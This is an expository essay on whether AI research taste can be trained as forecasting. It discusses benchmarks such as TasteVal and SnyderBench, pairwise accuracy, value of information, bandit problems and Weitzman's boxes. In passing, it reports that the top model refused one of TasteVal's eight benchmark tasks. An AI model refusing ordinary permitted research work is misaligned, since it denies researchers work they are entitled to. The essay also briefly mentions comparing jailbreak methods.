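# Can research taste be learned as prediction from feedback?

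## What research taste is and the claim that it can be trained

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to choose which problem to work on, which idea to try, which experiment to run next and when to stop. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas and time to test two. She must choose before she knows how any of them would turn out, and she may never learn how the other eight would have turned out. If her taste is good, the two she picks will tend to do better than two drawn at random.

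Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the work that follows such a choice. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' research choices with those of human research communities, describes systems that generate ideas, run experiments and write papers. It is less clear whether a machine can also learn to choose well. Some AI researchers think it can, because they regard the choice as a forecast. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, ask whether a model can tell, before anyone tries an approach, that it will bring insights or improvements. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, hypothesise that models can make such forecasts better than human experts, because a model can take in far more papers and results than a person, who builds intuition one project at a time.

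### How people acquire taste

The idea that taste comes from feedback began as advice to human researchers. Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors newcomers to that field, gives the fullest version in his essay *My Research Process* (2025). He says that talent matters but people mostly learn taste, and he disagrees with colleagues, who often speak of it as a mystical quality.

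Nanda defines taste broadly, to cover any decision in a project that has no obvious right answer. Choosing the problem is the most visible of these, but a researcher also uses taste to tell an interesting anomaly from noise, to decide whether to dig deeper or move on, to design an experiment that cleanly separates two hypotheses, and to find the one claim worth making in messy results. Taste is partly a quick gut feeling that something looks promising or looks like a rabbit hole, and partly explicit knowledge of the field, which can support or overrule that feeling. He also includes a sense of what the field as a whole needs, and conviction, though he is wary of conviction because people tend to become confident long before their intuitions become correct.

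Nanda compares acquiring the intuition to "training a network". The intuition starts out poor and needs many varied examples to improve, but research provides few. An experiment may give its result in hours or days, but a researcher may wait months to find out whether the idea behind it was any good. He therefore expects people to get good at designing experiments well before they get good at choosing projects.

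In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) makes the same diagnosis, although he uses "taste" more narrowly, to mean choosing good problems. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year, while someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they test. Olah suggests using quicker substitutes for testing. A researcher can ask a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or see what happens when someone else publishes an idea the researcher also had. This feedback is worse than what the researcher would learn by testing the idea, but there can be orders of magnitude more of it. It can also mislead. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers whose replies Olah reprints, recalls that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias,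 because those who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to give advice.

Both essays rest on personal experience, and Olah calls his a rough note. They make it plausible that human taste responds to feedback, but they are weaker support for the idea that feedback is enough, since the researcher Nanda describes also reasons from explicit knowledge of the field. If a shortage of feedback holds people back, a machine might overcome it. Sourbut (2025), in *You can't skip exploration*, points out that copies of an AI system could share their experience directly and together gather far more observations than any person does in a lifetime.

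### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for training taste into a machine runs as follows.

1. Choosing research well is predicting its payoff, meaning whatever good the research yields by some stated measure, such as benchmark gain, citations or knowledge gained.
2. Machines have learned judgment of this kind before.
3. Enough research outcomes are on record, or can be produced, for a machine to learn from.
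4. The recorded outcomes are a fair guide to ideas that nobody has tried.
5. What a machine learns from them stays valid as fields change.

Therefore training can give a machine research taste.

Someone could accept the conclusion for tuning language models, where results arrive overnight, and reject it for choosing a ten-year programme in biology. The argument also depends on some premises more than others. It may still hold if the precedents are poor, though it would have less support. But if recorded outcomes are a poor guide to untried ideas, a model could predict past results very well and still be useless to the researcher with her ten ideas.

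Each premise has doubters. Taste may include abilities other than forecasting, such as coming up with ideas, and writers on the subject do not agree on a definition. Sourbut, for example, calls it a learned feel for the value of information, and by that standard a failed experiment can be an excellent choice. The usual precedents are formulas that predict from a few measurements, game-playing programs and automated laboratories. But most research lacks the fixed rules and final score that a game has.

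There may not be enough outcomes to train on, because each one takes time and money to produce. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* draws its training signal for research plans from existing papers instead, on the grounds that real trial and error is slow, expensive and potentially unsafe. Others would use experiment logs or have the AI run its own research. Sourbut thinks lab notes and interviews could convey some taste, but he notes that people learn more from doing research than from reading about it, and that much of what experts know isn't written down.

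Even a large record may be biased. Air Street Press' *AI needs science’s search history*, an article in an investor's newsletter, gives the example of a laboratory that considers five experiments and runs one. The record then contains only that experiment's outcome. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A model trained on the record can learn to imitate the laboratory's taste without anyone finding out whether that taste was good. Published papers add another bias, because failures are seldom published. What a model learns may also become outdated. Sourbut likens taste to capital that depreciates as the frontier moves, slowly in a steady field and very fast in AI.

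Measurements of today's models only partly fit the emphasis on feedback. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and measured how well they chose experiments. The best model matched the best human expert on each task with about 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), on tasks they had picked for quick feedback and easy checking. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both results are what one would expect if taste grows fastest where feedback is fast. The results of *IdeaTaste* fit this pattern less well. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models had less trouble finding the directions a research community would take than turning them into the concrete approaches it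 went on to pursue. All three papers tested general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of how much taste such models have now than of how much they could gain from training on outcomes.

### Learning from labels and from rewards

Training a machine-learning program means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit some signal. In supervised learning, the signal is a set of examples with the right answers attached. Wen and colleagues built such a set from AI conference papers. Each example describes a research goal and two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its own rules. The right answer, or outcome label, records which idea did better on a majority of the benchmarks in the paper. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 such pairs, which means they continued training the finished model on these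 new examples. They tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without access to the results, the model predicted them from the descriptions and from older papers.

Reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can write down the right answer but a person or program can rate an attempt. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The part of the system that proposes or chooses actions is called the policy. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* uses a cake to illustrate the information lost when feedback is reduced to a single number. The taster likes the ganache and wants more cherries but writes down only "4/5", so the baker has to work out the rest by correlating scores with recipes over hundreds or thousands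 of cakes. When rating every attempt by hand would cost too much, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to do the rating.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use all of these parts. Their reward model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and year and says which one gathered more citations. They trained it by reinforcement learning too, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an outcome label can serve either method. Their policy, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper and writes a group of G follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every idea in the group with every other, and the reward for an idea is its share of wins:

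reward = comparisons won ÷ (G − 1)

In a group of five, an idea that beats three of the other four scores 0.75. Training then makes ideas that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. This process involves no experiments, so Scientific Thinker learns Scientific Judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones. Tong and colleagues concede that other language models also did most of the grading of the final ideas.

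### Pairwise accuracy and the swapped-order rule

Most of these studies report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the idea or paper that did better. Comparing two ideas is easier than giving one idea a score out of ten, and comparisons are enough to choose which ideas to pursue. The researcher's ten ideas form 45 pairs, so she could have a judge compare all 45 and test the two ideas with the most wins.

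Language models' answers often depend on which item comes first in the question, so Wen and colleagues and Tong and colleagues ask about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right. Under this rule, a judge with no skill can score below the usual 50%, depending on how it picks. A judge that answers at random each time scores 25%, because it is right both times in a quarter of pairs. One that always picks the first item scores 0%, because it is right in only one of the two orders. One that always picks the title that comes earlier in the alphabet still scores 50%, because swapping the order doesn't change its choice.

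The rule thus measures discernment and consistency together. If s is the share of pairs with both answers right and m is the share with exactly one right, then plain accuracy, the share of single answers that are right, is s + m/2. Since m can be anything from 0 to 1 − s, plain accuracy lies between s and (1 + s)/2.

The smallest model that Tong and colleagues tested scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. A score of 5.3% is compatible with getting up to about 53% of single answers right, as a model with little knowledge and a strong preference for one position would. After training, the model got at least 61.9% of single answers right, so as few as nine of the 57 points gained may reflect better judgment. The rest may come from giving the same answer in both orders. Wen and colleagues describe off-the-shelf models as no better than random guessing, and GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning.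 That description is correct if the model was consistent, but if its answer often changed with the order, it may have got as many as 76% of single answers right. The human experts in the same study answered each pair only once, so for them 50% is plain guessing, and comparing their scores with the model's, if anything, puts the model at a disadvantage.

Pairwise accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Tong and colleagues kept pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and near-ties would be harder. Pairwise accuracy gives every pair equal weight, but some pairs matter more to the researcher with ten ideas. Her best idea appears in only nine of the 45 pairs. A judge that ordered the other nine ideas perfectly but ranked the best one last would still score 80%, and she would use her two tests on the second-best and third-best ideas.

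## Does choosing research reduce to forecasting its payoff?

The argument for training a machine to have research taste rests on the premise that choosing research well means predicting its payoff. Whether this is true depends partly on what taste means, and people who try to measure or teach it define it differently.

### Three definitions

Tong and colleagues give the most formal definition. They write cₜ(p) for the number of new citations that a paper p receives in year t after publication. Nobody knows this number in advance, so they use its expected value, E[cₜ(p)], which is the average over all the ways things might go. The paper's potential impact is the sum over all future years:

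I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

They then divide taste into two abilities. Judgement is how accurately a model picks the paper with the higher I from a pair. Ideation is the average I of the ideas a model proposes after reading a starting paper. A model has strong scientific taste if it does well at both.

The sum can be infinite, so in practice Tong and colleagues stop after a fixed number of years. A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes I(p), because a paper has only one history and its citation count is a single draw from the possibilities. Ideas are harder still to measure, because an idea gathers no citations until someone carries it out and writes it up, and how many it then gets depends on who that is. The definition also ignores the resources a paper required, so one that took a month counts the same as one that took ten years.

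Cost is central to the definition that Jaffe and Sherburn use. They describe research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but their benchmark, TasteVal, leaves out picking problems. They call the rest experimental taste and measure it by how little computing time a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ hours the model needs to reach the same score

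If the expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and the model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste.

Nanda's definition is much broader. It covers every research decision without an obvious right answer, but includes no formula or single measure of payoff.

The same person can do well by one definition of taste and badly by another. A researcher who foresees which topics will become popular may waste half her experiments, and an efficient experimenter may spend a career on a problem nobody else cares about. Evidence that a machine has acquired taste in one sense is therefore only weak evidence that it has acquired taste in the others.

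### The case for the reduction

Any choice between projects implies a ranking. When the researcher with ten ideas picks two, she ranks each of the two above each of the eight she leaves, which makes 16 comparisons. If someone later tested all ten ideas, we could count how many of the 16 she got right. We could score her choice this way even if she made it on a gut feeling, with no forecast in mind.

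Decision theory offers a stronger version of this argument. If the options, the available information and the measure of payoff are fixed, and the aim is the highest average payoff, no method of choosing can beat picking the option with the highest expected payoff. A researcher's experience, feel for the field and explicit knowledge then improve her choice only by improving her estimates. The argument also covers the decision to stop, because stopping and continuing are options with their own payoffs.

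A researcher has to forecast how much good it will do to run an experiment, which may include the value of the information she gains. The experiment she expects to give the best result is not necessarily the one she should run, because she learns little from an experiment whose result she already knows.

The argument is sound if we accept the measure, the aim and the list of options it assumes, but critics can dispute all three.

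### Objections and replies

Two researchers can agree on every forecast and still choose different projects, because one wants to cure a disease and the other wants to understand how a cell works. Forecasts cannot settle which of them is right, because choosing how to measure payoff is a value judgment.

Tong and colleagues argue that scientific taste is more than private preference. They cite Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as such a verdict. But anyone who publishes can cite a paper, whether or not they are a qualified judge of it. Mahajan and colleagues, who built TastyBench on citation velocity (how fast a paper gathers citations), call their own metric flawed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton instead asked experienced safety researchers which AI safety proposals they preferred.

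I think the better reply is to concede the point and claim only that, once somebody has chosen the measure, the rest of the choice is a forecast. A machine would then have good taste by that measure, and anyone who rejected the measure would have no reason to follow the machine. This concession matters because Nanda includes a sense of what the field needs in taste, and the reduction leaves that part to whoever sets the measure.

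Rating ideas is also a different skill from having them. A perfect judge who sees ten poor ideas can only pick the least poor. The case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggest that current systems can be better at proposing ideas than at judging them. A team based at Princeton gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

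A good judge can partly make up for a weak proposer. A program can generate a thousand ideas and keep those the judge rates highest, or it can train the proposer on the judge's ratings, as Tong and colleagues do. This only works if some of the thousand ideas are good and the judge makes very few mistakes. If one idea in a thousand is excellent, and the judge approves it along with 1% of the others, about ten of the eleven approved ideas will be mistakes. Forecasting can therefore replace some invention, but the forecasts have to be much more accurate than those a researcher needs to choose between ten ideas of her own.

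Another worry is that a good forecaster will favour safe, dull work. Suppose one project will certainly gather 30 citations, while another has a 5% chance of gathering 1,000 and otherwise gathers none. The risky project has the higher expected count, 50 against 30, so it has the higher potential impact by Tong and colleagues' definition. But the safe project will gather more citations 95% of the time, so a judge trained to predict which paper gathered more will earn the most reward by picking the safe one.

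This is a fault in the training target, and a developer could fix it by training a model to predict average payoff, or the chance of an exceptional success, instead of the likelier winner. That would be difficult, because exceptional successes are rare and give a model few examples to learn from. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, divide work between agents and people in a way that reflects this difficulty. Their agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem with a well-specified goal: training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They hope that handing such problems to agents will free people for the "vaguer, riskier bets" that most need human judgment.

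The objection I find hardest to answer is that some problems become good only after someone reframes them. Suppose a researcher's new method fails to improve a benchmark score. She looks at the failures, finds that many of the benchmark's answers are wrong, and decides to study errors in benchmarks instead. That study was not among the ideas she started with, so ranking them could not have led her to it. A defender of the reduction can reply that spending a week rethinking the question is also an option whose payoff she can forecast. That is true, but even a correct forecast that the week will be worthwhile would not give her the new question.

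Reframing also makes the data less reliable. A model trained on the finished paper learns that the final question succeeded, but the paper may never mention the question the researcher chose at the start. The Princeton team's agents were poor at reframing. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. The agents responded to criticism from their own AI reviewers mainly by adding caveats.

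### TasteVal

TasteVal tests choices in conditions close to those the decision-theoretic argument assumes, because Jaffe and Sherburn fix both the problem and the measure.

The benchmark has 8 tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, but they describe an unused one. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages, and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's prediction error, averaged equally across the languages. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the pool contains only about 12 million in Zulu. The researcher must decide how much text to repeat, how strictly to filter it, and which of these questions is worth testing with an experiment.

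To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and reads the reports. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single GPU. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from another set it never sees.

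The expert baseline came from 24 people who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. The experts were paid to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

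Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so they took the lower of the two final scores and measured how soon the stronger attempt reached it. GPT-4 had a compute multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had the multiplier of about 2.3 mentioned earlier. It refused one of the eight tasks, but when all the models were compared on the other seven, its multiplier was almost the same, at 2.25.

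The interval around the 2.3 is wide because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. The division of labour does not seem to have distorted the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 as Researcher alone.

A natural objection is that TasteVal measures skill at optimizing a metric, which is a small part of taste. Somebody else has chosen the problem, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Brooker (2025), writing about computer systems research, argues that choosing a problem takes more experience and insight than "hill climbing" (making successive improvements towards a set goal).

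Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by novelty. It labelled many as tuned versions of a known recipe or new combinations of published parts, and some as containing a part that the Researcher had substantially modified. It found no newly invented parts, and neither did a search through about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful attempts. This supports the objection, but the human experts invented nothing by the same standard. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% contained a modified part. The result is therefore better evidence about what the tasks reward than about a difference between models and people.

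In the other experiment, they hid the metric on four tasks. The Researcher knew that a score existed, but not how the Coder would calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the human experts could see the metric. Both models built their own tests in response. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Finding a good stand-in for an unknown goal is closer to researchers' ordinary work, and the models could do some of it.

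TasteVal also tests the link between taste and forecasting more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts and asked models to predict each score from the experiment's description and the results that came before it. They measured the error relative to how much scores had been changing in that attempt. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring meant that no method could get below about 0.211. Models had closed about half of this gap. Their predictions have improved fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, whereas compute multipliers began to rise much faster in December 2025. If predicting scores were most of experimental taste, one might expect both to start improving faster at the same time. The scales are too different for this to be strong evidence, but it suggests that the newer models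 also improved at something else, such as thinking of better experiments to run.

The transcripts also point to a weakness in interpreting results. The strongest human experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A researcher who mistakes noise for progress will base her next forecast on wrong results.

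### SnyderBench

TasteVal omits the choice of problem. Hall and Myers included it in SnyderBench, which they built around the work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. Hall, a professor of political economy at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, is Snyder's former student and frequent co-author.

Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic were asked to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a design that could answer it. The models first read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then made 15 attempts each, yielding over 260 usable proposals. Doctoral candidates in the field and AI graders compared these with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. The graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach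 us more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat Snyder's published designs. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history separates otherwise similar cases. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

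In the same report, Fable 5.1 was the only model clearly better than Snyder at choosing questions, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. Astra 6.2's designs were excellent, but it chose worse questions than some less capable models.

The comparison is hard for the models because Hall and Myers used papers that had already become highly cited. Even a good researcher's new questions might look weak next to another researcher's greatest successes. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so SnyderBench measures what graders find convincing and important, and a design they prefer may still fail for lack of data.

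Hall and Myers also found that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. They wonder whether quality is a meaningful concept for political science questions, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. I doubt the disagreement explains everything, because if graders had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time, and most models won less often than that. The graders may have shared a general preference for the published questions without agreeing on how to rank particular ones.

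The gap between designs and questions fits a limited form of the reduction. People who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a design separates cause from coincidence, so a model has something definite to predict. They have no comparable standard for whether a question is worth asking. Someone training a model to choose questions could supply one, such as citations after ten years or the number of later studies that use the answer. The model could then forecast well by that standard, but political scientists could still reasonably disagree about whether the questions it chose were worth asking.

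## Models of research choice: bandits and the value of information

A researcher who believes that a new method has a 50% chance of working can't decide from that alone whether to adopt it, test it or drop it. She also needs to know what success and failure would be worth, how much time and money a test would take, and what she would do differently after seeing the result. Decision theorists combine all of this in the value of information, which is how much knowing a result before deciding improves a decision, on average.

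### What a test is worth

Suppose a researcher gains 10 if she adopts a method that works, loses 6 if she adopts one that doesn't, and gains nothing if she drops it. A test that always gives the right answer reduces her payoff by 1. If she is 50% confident that the method works, adopting it untested is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. Testing first is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, because she then adopts the method only if it works. At 95% confidence, adopting it untested is worth 9.2 and testing first is worth 8.5, because the test would prevent a loss only one time in twenty.

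| Confidence that the method works | Best choice without a test | Testing first | Value of the result, before the test's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 (drop) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 37.5% | 0 (drop or adopt) | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2 (adopt) | 4 | 3 |
| 95% | 9.2 (adopt) | 8.5 | 0.3 |

The test is worth running if her confidence is between 10% and about 83%. Outside that range, she can already predict the result too well. With the stakes fixed, an experiment is least worth running when its result is easiest to predict. However, its value peaks when her confidence is 37.5%, not 50%, where the result is hardest to predict. At 37.5%, adopting and dropping are equally good bets, so the result helps her most in choosing between them.

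A test can be worth nothing even when its result is uncertain. Suppose the test is right only 80% of the time and she starts out 95% confident that the method works. The method has a 23% chance of failing the test, but even then she should still be about 83% confident, so she would adopt it whatever the result. At 50% confidence, the same test is worth 1.4, slightly more than it costs.

In general:

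value of information = average payoff if she chooses after seeing the result − average payoff of the best choice now

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that the expected value of free information is never negative. A researcher who has seen a result can still do what she would have done without it, so on average a free result cannot hurt her. She gains nothing if she was already certain of the result, or if every possible result would lead her to the same choice. Good published his proof in 1967, but according to Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had proved the central result in 1931.

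The proof assumes that the experiment leaves its object unchanged. Skyrms illustrates an exception with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and is sure it is dry because he has just lit it. The proof also assumes that the researcher will interpret the result correctly and act on it. If she mistakes noise for progress, a free experiment may leave her worse off.

Much basic research isn't meant to inform a particular decision. For this kind of research, Pettigrew presents a second theorem, by Graham Oddie, according to which gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs and very often raises it. The theorem gives curiosity a value of its own, but it is little help in choosing a subject, because even trivial inquiries make a person's beliefs more accurate. Pettigrew's example, taken from the philosopher Jane Friedman, is counting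 the windows of the Chrysler Building.

### Taste as a feel for this value

Researchers rarely do this arithmetic, because they would have to list every result an experiment might give, the best response to each, the experiments that might follow, and so on. Instead they use what Sourbut defines as taste, a learned feel for the value of information.

He distinguishes the quality of a researcher's experiments from how many she runs and how much she learns from each. Taste helps her choose better experiments, and so does explicit reasoning about what to try next, which he calls exploratory planning. He thinks planning ultimately depends on taste, because comparing two designs requires some sense of what a good one looks like. Taste in his sense includes both coming up with experiments and judging them, abilities he compares to those of a chef and a food critic. Some general habits, such as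 open-mindedness, carry over between fields, but a sense of which experiments are informative mostly does not.

If Sourbut is right, choosing research is still a kind of forecasting, but most of the outcome labels described so far record the wrong thing. If a method that everyone expected to work fails, and the failure saves a field years of wasted effort, the experiment was excellent, but Wen and colleagues' data would still list the method as the loser of its pair.

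To label an experiment with the value of its information, we would have to compare what people did after it with what they would have done without it, and nobody observes the latter. A laboratory could partly approximate this comparison by having researchers write down their predictions and plans before each experiment, then recording which results changed the plans. These records would still omit the value of a result to people outside the laboratory.

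### Bandit problems

The test in the example above served only to inform a later decision. But researchers often learn about a method by using it, so the same week of work produces both results and information about the method. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, chooses one each round, and sees only what that machine pays.

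Suppose a researcher's usual method succeeds in 60% of weeks. A new method has a 50% chance of working every week and a 50% chance of never working. If she has one week left, she should use the old method. If she has ten, the old method alone would give her 6 successes on average. If she tries the new method first, half the time it works and she gets 10 successes. Otherwise she loses a week and uses the old method for the other nine, which gives 5.4 successes on average. Trying the new method first therefore averages 7.7 successes. Her forecast for its first week is 50% in both cases, but with ten weeks she has time to use what she learns.

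The statistician John Gittins solved the problem exactly for independent options, when the gambler learns only from the option chosen and future payoffs count for less by a constant factor each round. He gave each option a number, now called the Gittins index. It is the fixed payoff per round that would make the gambler indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option while remaining free to switch to the fixed payoff later. The best policy is, in each round, to choose the option with the highest index.

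For the new method, suppose each week counts 90% as much as the one before. A fixed payoff of g a week is then worth 10g in total. Trying the new method is worth 10 if it works. If it doesn't, the researcher gets nothing this week and g a week from then on, which is worth 9g. So

10g = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9g

and g is about 0.91. She should try the new method even if her old one succeeds in 90% of weeks. If she cared only about this week, the index would be 0.5.

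Gittins indices are hard to compute in realistic problems, so programmers often use an upper-confidence rule instead. For each option, they add a bonus for uncertainty to the average payoff so far, and choose the option with the highest total. An article in the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog calls this optimism in the face of uncertainty and compares it to trying a new café, which might be amazing and which one or two visits may be too few to judge. In a well-known version by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), for payoffs between 0 and 1, the total is

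average payoff + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the option has had a turn. Suppose that after 100 rounds one method has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials and another 0.4 over 10. Their totals are 0.92 and 1.36, so the apparently worse method gets the next trial. If it keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and it gets fewer turns. Automated laboratories use similar rules, called acquisition functions, to pick experiments.

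A machine that chooses research ideas needs more than a forecast for each idea. It also needs to estimate how uncertain the forecast is and how many later choices could improve if the idea were tested. If it always picks the idea with the highest forecast, it can get stuck. When a good method fails the first time through bad luck, the machine may never try it again, and then no data will correct the forecast. The machine's choices therefore create selective labels, because outcomes are recorded only for the ideas it tries.

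### Weitzman's boxes

In other cases a researcher tries several routes to one goal and uses only the best. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) models this as a problem for Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown reward X and costs something to open. She can open as many as she likes in any order, but she keeps only the largest reward she finds. Heckman's lecture slides, *Gittins Index Excerpt* (2021), apply the same model to choosing between occupations or college majors.

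Weitzman's solution gives each box an index, z. Suppose Pandora already holds a reward of z. Opening the box helps her only if X is larger, and then by X − z. The box's index is the z at which the average improvement exactly covers the cost of opening it:

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

She should open the box with the highest index next, and stop when the best reward she has found is larger than every remaining index.

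Take two projects that each cost 1. Project A yields 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Project B yields 50 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. For A, the equation is 1 = 0.9 × (10 − z), so its index is about 8.9. For B, it is 1 = 0.1 × (50 − z), so its index is 40. On its own, A has an expected net payoff of 8 and B only 4. Yet the researcher should try B first:

B first: −1 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 11.2

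A first: −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.1 × 50) = 11.1

If she starts with A, she will try B whatever A yields, because even a reward of 10 is far below B's index. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives the same explanation for a similar example. If she starts with B and it succeeds, she can skip A. Her final reward is the same in either order, but starting with B saves the cost of A one time in ten, and this saving accounts for the whole difference of 0.1.

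In Weitzman's example, a company is considering two technologies for making the same product. One has lower costs, a shorter development time, a higher average payoff and less risk, but the company should develop the other first because a box's index depends only on rewards above the index. Making the bad outcomes worse and the good ones better, without changing the average, can raise the index but never lower it. Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs should be prime candidates for early investigation.

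Training a judge to predict average payoff would remove a bias towards safe work, but the judge would still put A before B, because A also has the higher average payoff. To get the order right, it has to forecast the value of a whole plan, such as "try B, and then A if B fails". The decision-theoretic case for treating choice as forecasting still holds, because plans are options too, but it needs forecasts that the results of single projects can't provide.

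Choosing the right order gains less than 1% both here and in Weitzman's example (56.3 against 55.9). Leaving out one of the projects would lose much more. The order is also right only if the researcher can try both projects. With money for only one, she should choose A. Weitzman warns that his rule does not determine which boxes to open when Pandora can open only some of them. A researcher with ten ideas and time for two tests has the same problem. She needs to compare pairs of ideas, and a risky idea may be worth more alongside a safe one than alongside another long shot.

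Weitzman's rule also requires Pandora to open a box before taking its contents. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) drops this requirement, so Pandora can skip inspection, as the researcher did when she was 95% confident and adopted the method untested. This can change both the best order for opening boxes and the point at which to stop.

### Dividing research among a group

The models so far describe one person's choices. Philosophers of science have used related models to ask how a community should divide its work. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can do better if some members work on a less promising approach, even when everyone agrees which approach is best.

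Suppose ten researchers can each work on one of two approaches to a problem, which succeed or fail independently. Each of the first five people on approach A adds 12 percentage points to its chance of success, up to 60%. Each of the first five on approach B adds 8 points, up to 40%. If all ten choose A because it has the better forecast, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem, compared with 76% if they split evenly.

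Kitcher suggested that the desire for credit could push scientists towards such a split. Suppose the people working on a successful approach share one unit of credit equally. If all ten work on the favourite, each expects 0.06 units, while the first to switch to the rival expects 0.08. People keep switching until seven work on the favourite and three on the rival, which gives the community about a 70% chance of success. This recovers more than half, but not all, of the chance of success lost when everyone worked on the favourite.

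Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used this approach to explain why science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, and he argued that the rule leads scientists to divide their efforts accordingly.

Kevin Zollman modeled research choice as a bandit problem. In his simulations, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods with unknown success rates. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better to her and learns from her own results and those of her contacts. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner, but they settled on the worse method more often than groups with fewer connections. A run of bad luck could turn the whole group against the better method at once, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.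 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found that this effect appears only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, when the available data make it hard to tell which method is better.

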